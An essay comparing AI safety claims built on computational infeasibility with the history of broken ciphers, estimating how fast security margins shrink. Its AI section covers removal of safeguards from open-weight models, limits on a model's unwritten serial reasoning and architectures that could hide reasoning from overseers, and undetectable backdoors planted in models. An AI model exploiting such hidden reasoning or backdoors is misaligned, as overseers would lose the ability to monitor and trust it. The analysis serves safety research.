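# How durable are AI safety arguments that rest on computational infeasibility

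## What a claim of computational infeasibility says

A task is computationally infeasible for someone if it would take more computing than that person can do in the time that matters. Cryptography, the discipline that keeps messages secret and signatures hard to forge, has depended on such tasks since the 1970s. A spy could in principle read most encrypted messages by trying one key after another, but the cipher's designer counts on there being too many keys to try. Part of the case for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now relies on computational infeasibility too. Some laws are based on the assumption that only a few developers can pay for the computing that a dangerous model would need. Companies that publish their models hope that removing the safeguards will cost more than a criminal is willing to spend. Such an argument can be sound when made and unsound ten years later, because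 computing gets cheaper and people find better methods.

Calling a task computationally infeasible combines four claims: how many operations the best known attack needs, what each operation costs, how much the party concerned can spend, and how long the task must remain infeasible. The best known attack is the published method that performs the task with the fewest operations. Any one of these claims can turn out wrong even if the others are true.

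Lenstra and Verheul worked from nearly the same list in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, a guide written around 2000. They asked users to decide how long the information needs protection, how infeasible an attack has to be, how fast attackers' computing resources will grow, and how fast the attacks themselves will improve. Their benchmark for infeasibility was the effort needed to break DES, the American standard cipher of 1977, which they took to be adequate for commercial use until 1982. That effort was about 1,100 years on one PC of their day. They chose this benchmark over requiring a million times the effort of the largest break so far, because they thought the million arbitrary and doubted that published breaks show the best anyone can do. "It may safely be assumed that unpublished work is many years ahead", they wrote.

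### Bits of security, and two kinds of cost

Cryptographers measure the effort needed to break a system in bits, where each additional bit doubles the effort. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system as having S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. For a good secret-key cipher, S is close to the length of the key in bits, because no attack is faster than trying every key. The cipher DES has 2^56 keys, and a search finds the right one after 2^55 trials on average.

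Where a better method exists, the length of the key flatters the system. RSA, a widely used public-key system, is secure only as long as nobody can split a large published number into its two prime factors. If trying the primes in turn were the best attack, Lenstra and Verheul point out, a number 112 bits long would protect as well as DES. But in 1988 John Pollard invented the number field sieve, and the time this method needs to factor a number n grows roughly as

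exp( (1.923 + o(1)) · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3) ).

This formula is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, but the formula doesn't specify how big it is for numbers used in practice. Dropping it gives about 2^87 for a 1,024-bit number and 2^117 for a 2,048-bit one. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the work by about 2^30, whereas it would multiply the work of simply trying primes by 2^512. The factor of 2^30 is a fair guide, but the two totals are not, which is why Lenstra and Verheul tied their recommendations to run times on a real processor.

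A defender needs to know how many operations or how much money an attack would take at one particular size. Asymptotic growth can be misleading about this in either direction. A method with far better asymptotic growth may be no faster at any size in use, while a trick that makes an attack a thousand times faster at every size removes about ten bits of security without changing the asymptotic formula. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes a recent result that so far matters more in theory than in practice, an algorithm from the AI company Anthropic that could theoretically solve some of the puzzles behind post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer, sees no immediate threat in it but warns against dismissing it.

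### Unproved hardness and physical limits

The amount of computation the best known attack needs is only an upper bound on the difficulty of breaking a system. To be sure the system is secure, one would need a proof that no attack, known or unknown, needs much less. Nobody has such a proof for any cipher in common use. A general proof would also settle whether P ≠ NP, the open question of whether some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptographers therefore rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no efficient method exists for solving a given mathematical problem.

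Proofs of computational hardness lag far behind what researchers believe, as a result from November 2026 shows. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as an easier first step toward it. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n table of numbers. The best known method takes about 2^n steps. Anthropic's proof shows that any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The Ω hides an unspecified constant. If that constant is set to 1, the guaranteed minimum for a 100 × 100 table is around 2,000 steps, fewer than the table has entries, while the best known method takes about 2^100. The theorem is a landmark,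 but its bound is too weak to use for choosing a key length.

A record of failed attacks takes the place of proof. Systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", as Anthropic (2026) put it in a joint statement with OpenAI, after researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies add that the weaknesses "have always existed". The discovery did not make the mathematics any easier, and people's earlier trust in it reflected how hard they had searched for weaknesses. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, concludes that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, while Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky. Both can be right, because a long record of failed attacks is real evidence,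 but it covers only past searchers and becomes weaker evidence when a new kind of searcher arrives. Lenstra and Verheul warned in their own guide that "a single bright idea" could make any popular system far weaker than expected, and this had already happened to some systems.

The firmest exception is a physical limit. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at about a billion times that. The energy use per operation of conventional machines at room temperature can therefore fall by at most a factor of about 2^30, or 30 bits.

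Riedinger (2026) applies the limit to key search in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, and the resulting figures hold however much chip-making improves. A data center that drew 65 megawatts for five years and lost no energy beyond Landauer's minimum would have about a 1 percent chance of finding a 128-bit key. For a 256-bit key, a machine as cold as deep space, powered by the sun's entire output over its remaining five billion years, would have a chance of about three in a hundred billion.

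They hold only if the cipher has no shortcut and the machine erases information as it computes. A shortcut would reduce the number of operations the task requires, and Landauer's principle limits only how many operations a given amount of energy allows. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computation can in principle avoid erasing information, and quantum search avoids it almost entirely. Riedinger finds that, if energy were the only constraint, a quantum computer running on 6.5 kilowatts could recover a 128-bit key in under a nanosecond, though such a machine may be hard to build. Riedinger also derives a separate limit for quantum computers, on energy multiplied by time, under which a key would need 394 bits to be as secure as a 128-bit key is against the conventional data center. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2022), in *Key Agreement and Oblivious Transfer from Free-Energy Limitations*, designed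 protocols whose security rests on Landauer's principle with no hardness assumption, but they call the protocols impractical.

### The margin and how it shrinks

The first three of the four statements fit into one number. Let C be the operations that the act needs by the best known method, and B the operations that the party can afford, which is its budget divided by the price of an operation. The margin, in bits, is

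m = log2(C / B).

If an attack takes 2^80 operations and the attacker can pay for 2^50, the margin is 30 bits. The margin depends heavily on the assumed attacker, since raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 billion reduces it by about 20 bits.

Better methods lower C. Cheaper hardware and larger budgets raise B. Because logarithms turn factors into sums, the yearly loss of margin is the sum of three rates, each in bits per year:

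loss per year = a + h + s,

where a is the rate at which algorithms improve, h the rate at which the price of an operation falls, and s the rate at which spending grows. A quantity that doubles every 18 months contributes two-thirds of a bit a year. Lenstra and Verheul used exactly that figure for hardware, and again for progress in attacks on RSA and its relatives, which matched the previous 25 years. They let budgets double every ten years, a tenth of a bit annually. Together this makes about 1.4 bits a year. For secret-key ciphers they set the algorithm term at zero, on the reasoning that users would abandon any cipher that turned out to have a shortcut. That is reasonable for a system whose users can switch, and a poor guide for one whose users cannot.

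The fourth statement, the period, is the margin divided by the yearly loss. In an invented case, a margin of 30 bits shrinks by 1.5 bits a year, with 0.7 lost to algorithms, 0.6 to hardware and 0.2 to spending, so it lasts 20 years. If someone publishes a method today that saves 15 bits, half the margin goes at once and the rest lasts ten years. If the same method appears in year ten, when 15 bits are left, it removes the whole margin at once.

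Hardware prices and budgets move fairly smoothly, so a planner can extrapolate them. Algorithms improve in irregular jumps, and the average rate over past decades is a poor guide to the size of the next jump. Cryptographic schemes have lost their security margins both gradually and in a single step. AI has also begun to contribute to algorithmic improvements. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports improved attacks on a post-quantum signature scheme and on a reduced version of the standard cipher AES.

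An attack can still succeed when the margin is above zero, and two claims with equal margins can carry quite different risks. With a 10-bit margin, an attacker can do about a thousandth of the work. In a key search, that gives about a one in a thousand chance of success. Against systems built on elliptic curves, another public-key family, the chance is proportional to the square of the share of work done, so it is about one in a million. A partial attempt at factoring an RSA number yields nothing.

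### AI safety claims of the same form

Several arguments about AI have this structure, whether or not their proponents put it in these terms. They differ most in who is assumed to be unable to do something.

| Who is supposed to be unable | To do what | What the inability rests on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at large | Train a dangerous model | The price of training, and the lack of a much cheaper method | More developers can train one |
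| A misuser | Undo a safeguard | The cost of the cheapest way to remove it | The safeguard no longer protects |
| The model itself | Reason at length unseen | A cap on consecutive steps between written words | Overseers lose sight of the reasoning |
| An inspector | Detect tampering with a model | Hardness assumptions from cryptography | Detection may become possible, which helps the defender |

The case of developers at large fits the formula most closely. C is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The EU's AI Act already uses this measure, placing extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed that threshold. The erosion is fast by cryptographic standards. An older estimate by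 CNAS, a Washington think tank, is that algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training to a fixed capability about a thousandfold in five years, or 2 bits a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed about sixfold a year. That is 2.6 bits a year, about four times the rate Lenstra and Verheul allowed for attacks on RSA.

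There is also no single budget to compare with. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which the largest investor reaches a capability first and those with moderate budgets follow as efficiency improves. The claim "developers cannot do this" becomes false as soon as the richest developer it covers can do it. C is getting harder to state, too. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of total compute when the EU drafted its law, but much of the gain in capability now comes from work that the usual counts often omit, such as training on another model's output.

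For a misuser, the claim concerns how much work it takes to undo a safeguard in an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concede in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so protection can only make the job laborious. The claim is therefore about a margin, and it is a demanding one because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the safeguard has to outlast every later improvement in removing it. Guarantees are scarce, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that one proposed measure of protection sets no minimum on the time that removal takes.

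The claim about the model itself is stated in consecutive steps instead of money. A language model of the standard design passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, so any long chain of reasoning has to run through the text it writes, where people can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models can perform at most about 4,500 simple operations in sequence between one written token (a word or part of one) and the next, and the largest about 11,700. This gives B a firm ceiling, which cryptographers rarely have. C is less certain, because the claim that some kinds of planning need more steps than a shallow network can supply rests on "widely believed conjectures", which are themselves hardness assumptions. Price and spending matter less here than the model's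 design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number of hidden steps has grown slowly across open-weight models, but that architectures which reason without words could raise it by a large amount, so a single design decision could use up a margin that had looked stable for years.

When the inspector is the one facing an infeasible problem, the infeasibility protects the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of model, so that slight changes to an input flip the output. Under standard hardness assumptions, no efficient test can tell such a model from a clean one, even with full access to its weights and training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that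 backdoors planted through corrupted training data do not have the same protection. Where the proof does apply, an advance against the underlying problem would remove the guarantee that inspection must fail. Such an advance could also create a new risk, because one of the constructions uses digital signatures to keep outsiders from exploiting the backdoor. Anyone who learned to forge those signatures might be able to use the backdoor as well as find it.

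## Cryptographic attacks that became affordable by degrees

Few broken systems have a good record of how their security margin shrank, because that requires both a published estimate of the resources an attack would need and a later measurement of what the attack used. Three well-known systems have both. DES, the American cipher of 1977, was broken because hardware became cheaper, while the method of attack stayed the same. RSA-129, a challenge number from the inventors of RSA, was factored mainly because methods improved. Cheaper hardware and better methods both reduced the security margin of SHA-1, a function that underlies many digital signatures.

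### DES: the same search on cheaper machines

The National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, published its proposal for DES in March 1975. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford, thought the cipher might be sound but its 56-bit key was a little short. Diffie (1998), in his *Foreword* to a book about breaking DES, recalls first estimating that a machine that could find a key in a week would cost $650 million. By the time he and Martin Hellman published their design in 1977, they had cut the estimate to $20 million and about a day. Their machine was to have a million chips, each trying one key per microsecond in its own part of the key space. It would find a key in ten hours on average, at a cost of about $5,000 per key, which they expected to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

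The National Bureau of Standards put the question to a workshop of 20 outside specialists in August 1976. The *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) gives their estimate that a similar million-chip machine would cost $72 million and be completed in 1990, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. The participants agreed on the number of keys but disagreed about the chips. Fast, dense and cheap chips all existed, but no one could yet buy a chip that was all three. One participant thought a million such chips would cost closer to $100 each than $10.

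Michael Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research in Canada, gave a detailed answer 17 years later in *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993). He designed a machine down to its logic gates, using only mature technology to avoid guessing about the future. A $1 million machine would contain 57,600 chips at $10.50 each and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Development would cost another $500,000.

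The designs can be compared by multiplying each machine's price by the hours it needs to find a key. By that measure, Wiener's was about 200 times cheaper than the machine the workshop expected for 1990, and still more than 100 times cheaper with development costs included. Diffie and Hellman made a smaller error in the other direction, expecting the cost to fall sooner than it did. Their estimate of $5,000 per key assumes five years of continuous use. On the same basis, Wiener's design would have found keys for about $80 each in 1993 and $13 in 1997, so the $50 key they predicted arrived around 1994, about eight years late.

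The 1997 price comes from Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search An Update* (1997). It is the cleanest measurement of hardware progress in this history because the method, design and budget stayed fixed. Four copies of the old chip now fit in the same area of silicon and ran one and a half times as fast, so a $1 million machine could find a key in 35 minutes. That is a loss of 2.6 bits of security in about four and a half years, or 0.6 bits a year.

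Over short periods, skill in design mattered more than hardware progress. Two other engineers, Garon and Outerbridge, had estimated that a $1 million machine would need nine days in 1995. Wiener's design cost the same and was 60 times faster with 1993 technology. The two designs were both competent, yet they differed by six bits, or ten years of hardware progress at the rate Wiener measured. A defender who had relied on the first estimate would have overestimated the security margin by six bits.

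People began to carry out real searches only in the late 1990s. In 1997 internet volunteers found a DES key in five months and won a prize from the company RSA. Wiener calculated that 21 of the updated chips would have matched all their computers. A second group took 39 days to find a key in 1998. Then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a working machine in under a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. This was lucky, because it had tried only a quarter of the keys by then, and an average search would have taken nearly five days. In January 1999 the EFF combined the machine with a worldwide network of computers and found another key in nearly 23 hours (EFF 1999).

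Better algorithms contributed almost nothing to the falling price of breaking DES. Researchers discovered two analytic attacks around 1990, but each needed about 2^47 messages encrypted under the same key, so Wiener judged them to be of theoretical interest only. Larger budgets contributed nothing either, since the sum required fell from one that only a government would spend to one that a charity could raise. Between the 1977 design and Wiener's update about 20 years later, the price of finding a key fell by 8.4 bits, and DES had little margin against a government to start with.

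DES traffic from the 1980s also became readable to anyone who had recorded it. Diffie expected people to keep using the cipher for decades because they had invested so much in the equipment.

### RSA-129 and the 40 quadrillion years

In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number and offered $100 to the first person to read a message encrypted with it, which meant finding the number's two prime factors. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years, even on an imaginary machine that could multiply such numbers once every nanosecond. The factors were found in April 1994. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and colleagues) reports that about 600 volunteers ran the search on more than 1,600 machines for less than 220 days. It estimates the work at 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS years.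 One MIPS year is the work of a computer running a million instructions a second for a year, so the total was about 2^57 instructions.

Hardware explains very little of the gap between 40 quadrillion years and eight months. Rivest's imaginary machine would still have been hard to build in 1994, but Atkins and colleagues calculated that a method from the 1980s would have had a fair chance of finding the factors on that machine in two months. Better methods alone account for this improvement by a factor of 240 quadrillion, or 58 bits.

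It would be a mistake, though, to spread those 58 bits evenly over 17 years. Rivest's figure corresponds to about 2^110 multiplications, and by 1994 nobody could say where it had come from. Rivest did not remember. Atkins and colleagues suspect that it rested on an older method and contained a slip of a factor of ten. Within a year, the paper in which the inventors set out RSA for other researchers gave the running time of a much faster method by Richard Schroeppel as

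exp( √(ln n · ln ln n) ).

The formula gives about 2^59 operations for the challenge number, or roughly 20 years on Rivest's machine. It leaves out an unknown correction and one computationally heavy step, so it is partly luck that the result is close to the work done in 1994. Even so, the work required was already some 51 bits below the famous estimate by 1978, before anyone had seriously tried to factor the number. Progress over the next 16 years removed another 7 to 13 bits, depending on which of the 1994 methods one counts, or 0.4 to 0.8 bits a year. The famous estimate failed mainly because it misjudged what was possible at the time.

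Other forecasts also underestimated progress in factoring. The number theorist Richard Guy wrote in 1976 that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the century ended. O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge* lists numbers of 100, 110 and 120 digits that were factored in 1991, 1992 and 1993. Because of this progress, Atkins and colleagues avoided a firm prediction about 512-bit numbers, then a common size for RSA keys. They calculated that their own method would need at least 500,000 MIPS years to factor one, and noted that the newer number field sieve would probably do better. In August 1999 Stefania Cavallar and colleagues used that sieve to factor a 512-bit number in about 8,000 MIPS years, so changing methods had reduced the computation by a factor of about 60, or six bits.

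After that the records advanced at a steadier pace. Researchers factored a 768-bit number in 2009 and an 829-bit one in February 2020. The second took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Both teams used the number field sieve. The formula for that method, without its unknown term, implies that the 829-bit number needs about 15 bits more work than the 512-bit one. The work within reach therefore grew by 0.7 bits a year over two decades, including the gains from hardware, spending and refinements to the sieve. This is about half the rate that Lenstra and Verheul had allowed for, though they doubted that published records show the best anyone can do.

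### SHA-1 and a dated forecast

SHA-1 is a hash function that condenses a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Signing software usually signs the fingerprint instead of the file, so anyone who can produce two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. Finding a collision by chance takes about 2^80 attempts. The exponent is half of 160 because any two matching files will do, just as a small crowd is likely to include two people with the same birthday.

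SHA-1 became a standard in 1995, was attacked in theory in 2005, was partially broken in October 2015 and had a real collision on January 15, 2017 (Karpman, 2018, *Finding collisions for SHA-1*). The 2005 attack, by Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues, needed 2^69 operations, 11 bits fewer than the 2^80 needed for brute force. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin achieved the partial break, described in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, in ten days on 64 graphics processors, with about 2^57.5 operations. They chose the function's internal starting values, which a real attacker can't do. For the real collision, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017, *The first collision for full SHA-1*) used the equivalent of 2^63.1 operations, which took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time. This was 100,000 times faster than trying files at random.

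Five years earlier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier had reprinted a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel of what this would cost. Walker estimated that the best attack then known would take 2^60 operations of 2^14 processor cycles each, and divided that by the work a rented server could do in a year. This put the cost at $2.77 million in 2012. Assuming that servers doubled in power every 18 months at a constant rent, the cost would fall to $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. The forecast left out graphics processors, custom chips and any improvement in the attack, which Walker warned would lower the cost further.

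The forecast implies a cost of about $275,000 for 2017. Stevens and colleagues estimated that the more expensive phase of their attack would cost $560,000 at Amazon's standard rates, or $110,000 for someone willing to wait for cheaper spare capacity. Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the old estimate "pretty accurate", which was true for that year.

Walker's projection was less accurate by 2020, when *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) presented a better attack. Vumetric's news summary *Hash snag* (2020) puts the theoretical cost at $11,000 for an ordinary collision and $45,000 for a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker decides how each of the two files begins. Interpolating in Walker's series gives about $69,000 for an ordinary collision in 2020, roughly six times the reported cost. The more dangerous chosen-prefix attack already cost roughly what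 Walker had expected an ordinary collision to cost in 2021.

The forecast's success in 2017 also depended a good deal on luck. Within hours of Schneier's post, one reader pointed out that good software needed only about 2^8 cycles per operation, not 2^14. Another noticed that the quoted rent was for a much smaller server than the one in the calculation, which made the bill about ten times too low. The attack that finally worked also took three bits more work than Walker had assumed. The first error raised the forecast by about six bits and the other two lowered it by about as much, so correcting only one of them would have made the forecast worse. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the rates used to calculate it are right.

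Leurent and Peyrin needed about 2^61.2 operations for an ordinary collision, so better methods had removed about 19 bits of SHA-1's security in 25 years. Over the last three of those years, the price of a collision fell about tenfold from the lower of the 2017 figures. That drop is equivalent to 3.3 bits, of which roughly 1.9 came from the improved attack and 1.4 from cheaper computing, while spending made little difference.

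Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures "now offer virtually no security in practice", and showed how an attacker could transfer the certification of one person's encryption key to another key. Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, objected to the wording because the computation had taken two months and about $75,000, so a signature still protected against anyone without that much time and money. Both descriptions are accurate, but for different attackers. It is harder to excuse the older branch of GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, for still relying on SHA-1 by default to certify identities 15 years after the first theoretical attack.

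### RSA-2048 and machines that nobody has built

RSA keys of 2,048 bits are far beyond the reach of the number field sieve. A large enough quantum computer could break them with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, and researchers have since estimated how large it would have to be. They count physical qubits, the hardware units that store quantum information, most of which would be used to correct errors. Austin Fowler and colleagues put the number at around a billion in 2012. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced it to 20 million qubits running for eight hours in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to under a million running for less than a week in 2025. The 2019 and 2025 estimates assume the same hardware, a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbors and about one operation in a thousand fails. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, by Paul Webster and colleagues,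 lowered the estimate to under 100,000 qubits by using error-correcting codes that need fewer qubits but more distant connections between them.

The estimated number of qubits needed fell from a billion to 100,000 in 14 years, a loss of 13 bits that came entirely from theoretical work. Qubit counts overstate some of this progress. The 2019 design uses 20 million qubits for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. At the limits Gidney states, the 2025 design uses a million qubits for a week, or 168 million qubit-hours, so it does about the same amount of work on a smaller machine. The trade still favors the attacker, because building the machine is the hard part and a week is a short wait for a valuable key.

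Nobody has completed an attack that would test these estimates the way the 1994 factorization tested Rivest's. The estimates depend on hardware behaving as assumed at a scale nobody has tried.

### Ciphers that held

AES replaced DES as the American standard in 2001, after a public contest with 15 entries. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues published an attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key that takes about 2^126.1 operations, against 2^128 for trying every key. Ten years of cryptanalysis had thus reduced the security of AES by about two bits, and refinements since then have reduced it by only fractions of another. An attack from 2009 on the 256-bit version takes far fewer operations, about 2^99.5, but it works only if the victim encrypts data under several keys with a particular mathematical relationship, which a properly designed system avoids. Researchers, lately with the help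 of AI, have made more progress against shortened versions. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds, and the established attacks that clearly beat key search stop at seven.

The most important difference between AES and DES is that AES keys are at least 72 bits longer. DES also held up well as an algorithm, and after 20 years of study the practical way to break it was still to try the keys. At the 0.6 bits a year that Wiener measured, hardware would need 120 years to make up the difference in key length, and the heat limit on conventional computers would stop it long before then. DES itself was easy to strengthen. Wiener recommended encrypting three times with different keys, and cited an estimate that this makes the cipher 10^13 times stronger even with only two separate keys.

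RSA keys are much longer than AES keys but have lost far more of their strength, so key length can't be the whole explanation. An RSA key is a number with a rich mathematical structure, and each advance in number theory may lead to a new attack on it. The designers of a cipher like AES try to leave no such structure, and they can add rounds with little slowdown for the user.

SHA-1 has no number-theoretic structure either, yet it was broken. Older hash functions in its family had already shown serious weaknesses, and someone looking for a collision controls both files, which allows more freedom than attacking an unknown key. Yet SHA-256, a later member of the same broad family, has remained unbroken since the early 2000s, and the practical collisions that researchers published in 2024 reached only 31 of its 64 steps. AES and SHA-256 both have a large margin between the part that people can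 attack and the full version. Cryptographers can watch that margin shrink, so they have some warning before the full version is in danger. AES is among the most closely studied ciphers in the world, so neglect doesn't explain its survival, though luck may have played some part.

### Bits lost per year

The rates below measure different things. The rates for work exclude hardware progress, which would lower the price by about another half a bit a year.

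| System | Period | Quantity that fell | Bits lost | Bits per year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, published designs | 1977–1997 | Price of a key | 8.4 | 0.4 | Hardware |
| DES, one design | 1993–1997 | Price of a key | 2.6 | 0.6 | Hardware |
| RSA-129 | 1977–1994 | Work | 58 | 3.4 | Methods, and a poor first estimate |
| RSA records | 1999–2020 | Margin of larger keys | 15 | 0.7 | Hardware, spending and refinements |
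| SHA-1 collision | 1995–2020 | Work | 19 | 0.75 | Methods |
| SHA-1 collision | 2017–2020 | Price | 3.3 | 1.1 | Methods and hardware |
| RSA-2048, quantum | 2012–2026 | Qubits | 13 | 0.95 | Methods and machine design |
| AES-128 | 2001–2011 | Work | 1.9 | 0.2 | Methods |

Apart from RSA-129, whose first estimate was bad, the rates lie between 0.2 and 1.1 bits a year. These cases are not a fair sample of cryptography. Researchers can measure how much computation an attack takes only when somebody completes it, so unbroken systems usually contribute no figure. Contests add to the bias because their organizers choose targets that look almost breakable. People also remember the most embarrassing forecasts, such as the 40 quadrillion years, more than the many key lengths that proved adequate. A fairer count would include the four other finalists in the AES contest, none of which has been broken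 in practice in its full form. Secrecy biases the record the other way, because an intelligence agency that can break a cipher has every reason to let people keep trusting it.

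## Cryptographic attacks that removed the margin in one step

A steady yearly rate of loss suits systems that weakened gradually over decades. It is little use for systems that lose their whole margin at once, as several have after appearing safe for ten years or more. At the 0.75 bits a year that SHA-1 lost, a margin of 60 bits would last 80 years, but the signature scheme Rainbow lost about that many bits to a single paper.

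### SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and it was meant to be secure even against quantum computers. It built on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. SIKE's designers entered it in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards in 2017, and in July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. The designers intended the smallest version, SIKEp434, to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

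Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the end of the month. A user called Doge Protocol reported the attack on the competition's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), quoting a time of 62 minutes on one processor core. That is roughly 2^43 processor cycles instead of 2^128 trial keys, a loss of at least 85 bits of security. The published paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), gives a time of about ten minutes.

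Larger keys barely slowed the attack. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) lists times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three bigger versions of SIKE. The designers had meant the biggest to match AES with a 256-bit key, so its 128 extra bits of claimed security over the smallest version added only about 19 hours. The same program solved a scaled-down challenge, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in less than five minutes.

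SIKE's reputation rested on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves, and that problem is still hard. But Castryck (2023), in *Breaking SIKE*, stresses that attacking SIKE was an easier problem, because the protocol also required users to publish extra information about the secret map. There had been warnings about this information. Researchers showed in 2017 that it revealed the secret in unbalanced variants of the protocol, and they later extended the result. Those attacks did not work on SIKE itself, which used balanced parameters.

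Competent people had also tried to break SIDH and failed. In 2019 Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny presented *How to Not Break SIDH*. Both later helped write *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which describes a second, independently discovered break. Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem published in 1997, before SIDH existed.

### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005 as a more efficient relative of the older Oil and Vinegar scheme. It was one of three signature schemes in the final round of NIST's competition. In early 2022, Beullens showed in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* how to recover a secret key at the lowest security level in 53 hours on average. Cryptographers had believed this would take at least 2^128 operations, according to a summary of the same title by IBM Research, Beullens's employer.

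The 53-hour figure is for the parameters from the competition's second round, where the estimated work fell from 2^123 to 2^61. Rainbow's designers had since enlarged the parameters slightly, and breaking that version would take about 256 times as much work, or a year and a half on the same laptop. At the higher security levels, the new attacks removed only 20 to 27 bits and left the work at 2^131 or more. A bigger margin therefore protected some versions of Rainbow in practice, though it had not protected SIKE.

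Researchers published several attacks on Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s, but progress seemed to stop after 2008, and for about ten years this record looked reassuring. Then the NIST competition renewed interest in the subject. One group greatly improved an old attack, another showed that a second attack needed less computation than anyone had assumed, and *Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow* (Beullens, 2020) reduced the work needed to recover a key by 17 bits for one set of parameters and 53 bits for another. The designers answered that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements. That may have been true of the attacks then known, but three advances in quick succession suggested that progress had stopped earlier for lack of effort.

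### Discrete logarithms in small characteristic

In 2013, the discrete logarithm problem became much easier to solve in finite fields of small characteristic. A finite field is a finite number system built from a prime number, called its characteristic. The problem is to find how many times one element of the field must be multiplied by itself to produce another. Designers liked fields of characteristic 2 or 3 because computers handle them quickly.

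For decades the best known methods had running times of the form

L(α) = exp( c · (ln N)^α · (ln ln N)^(1−α) ),

where N is the size of the field and c a constant. An α of 1 means exponential growth in the length of N, and an α of 0 means polynomial growth. Don Coppersmith had reached α = 1/3 for characteristic 2 in 1984, the same value as the number field sieve has for factoring. It stayed there until 2013, when Antoine Joux brought it down to about 1/4. Within months Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues, in *A Heuristic Quasi-Polynomial Algorithm for Discrete Logarithm in Finite Fields*, had a method whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

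The gain also appeared in practice. In 2012 a Japanese team had needed 148 days on 252 processor cores to solve the problem in a 923-bit field. In May 2013 Joux solved it in a 6,168-bit field in under 550 processor-hours, though that field had a convenient form. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2014) call the period a "dramatic series of breakthroughs" and estimated that one curve rated at 128 bits of security had about 59 left.

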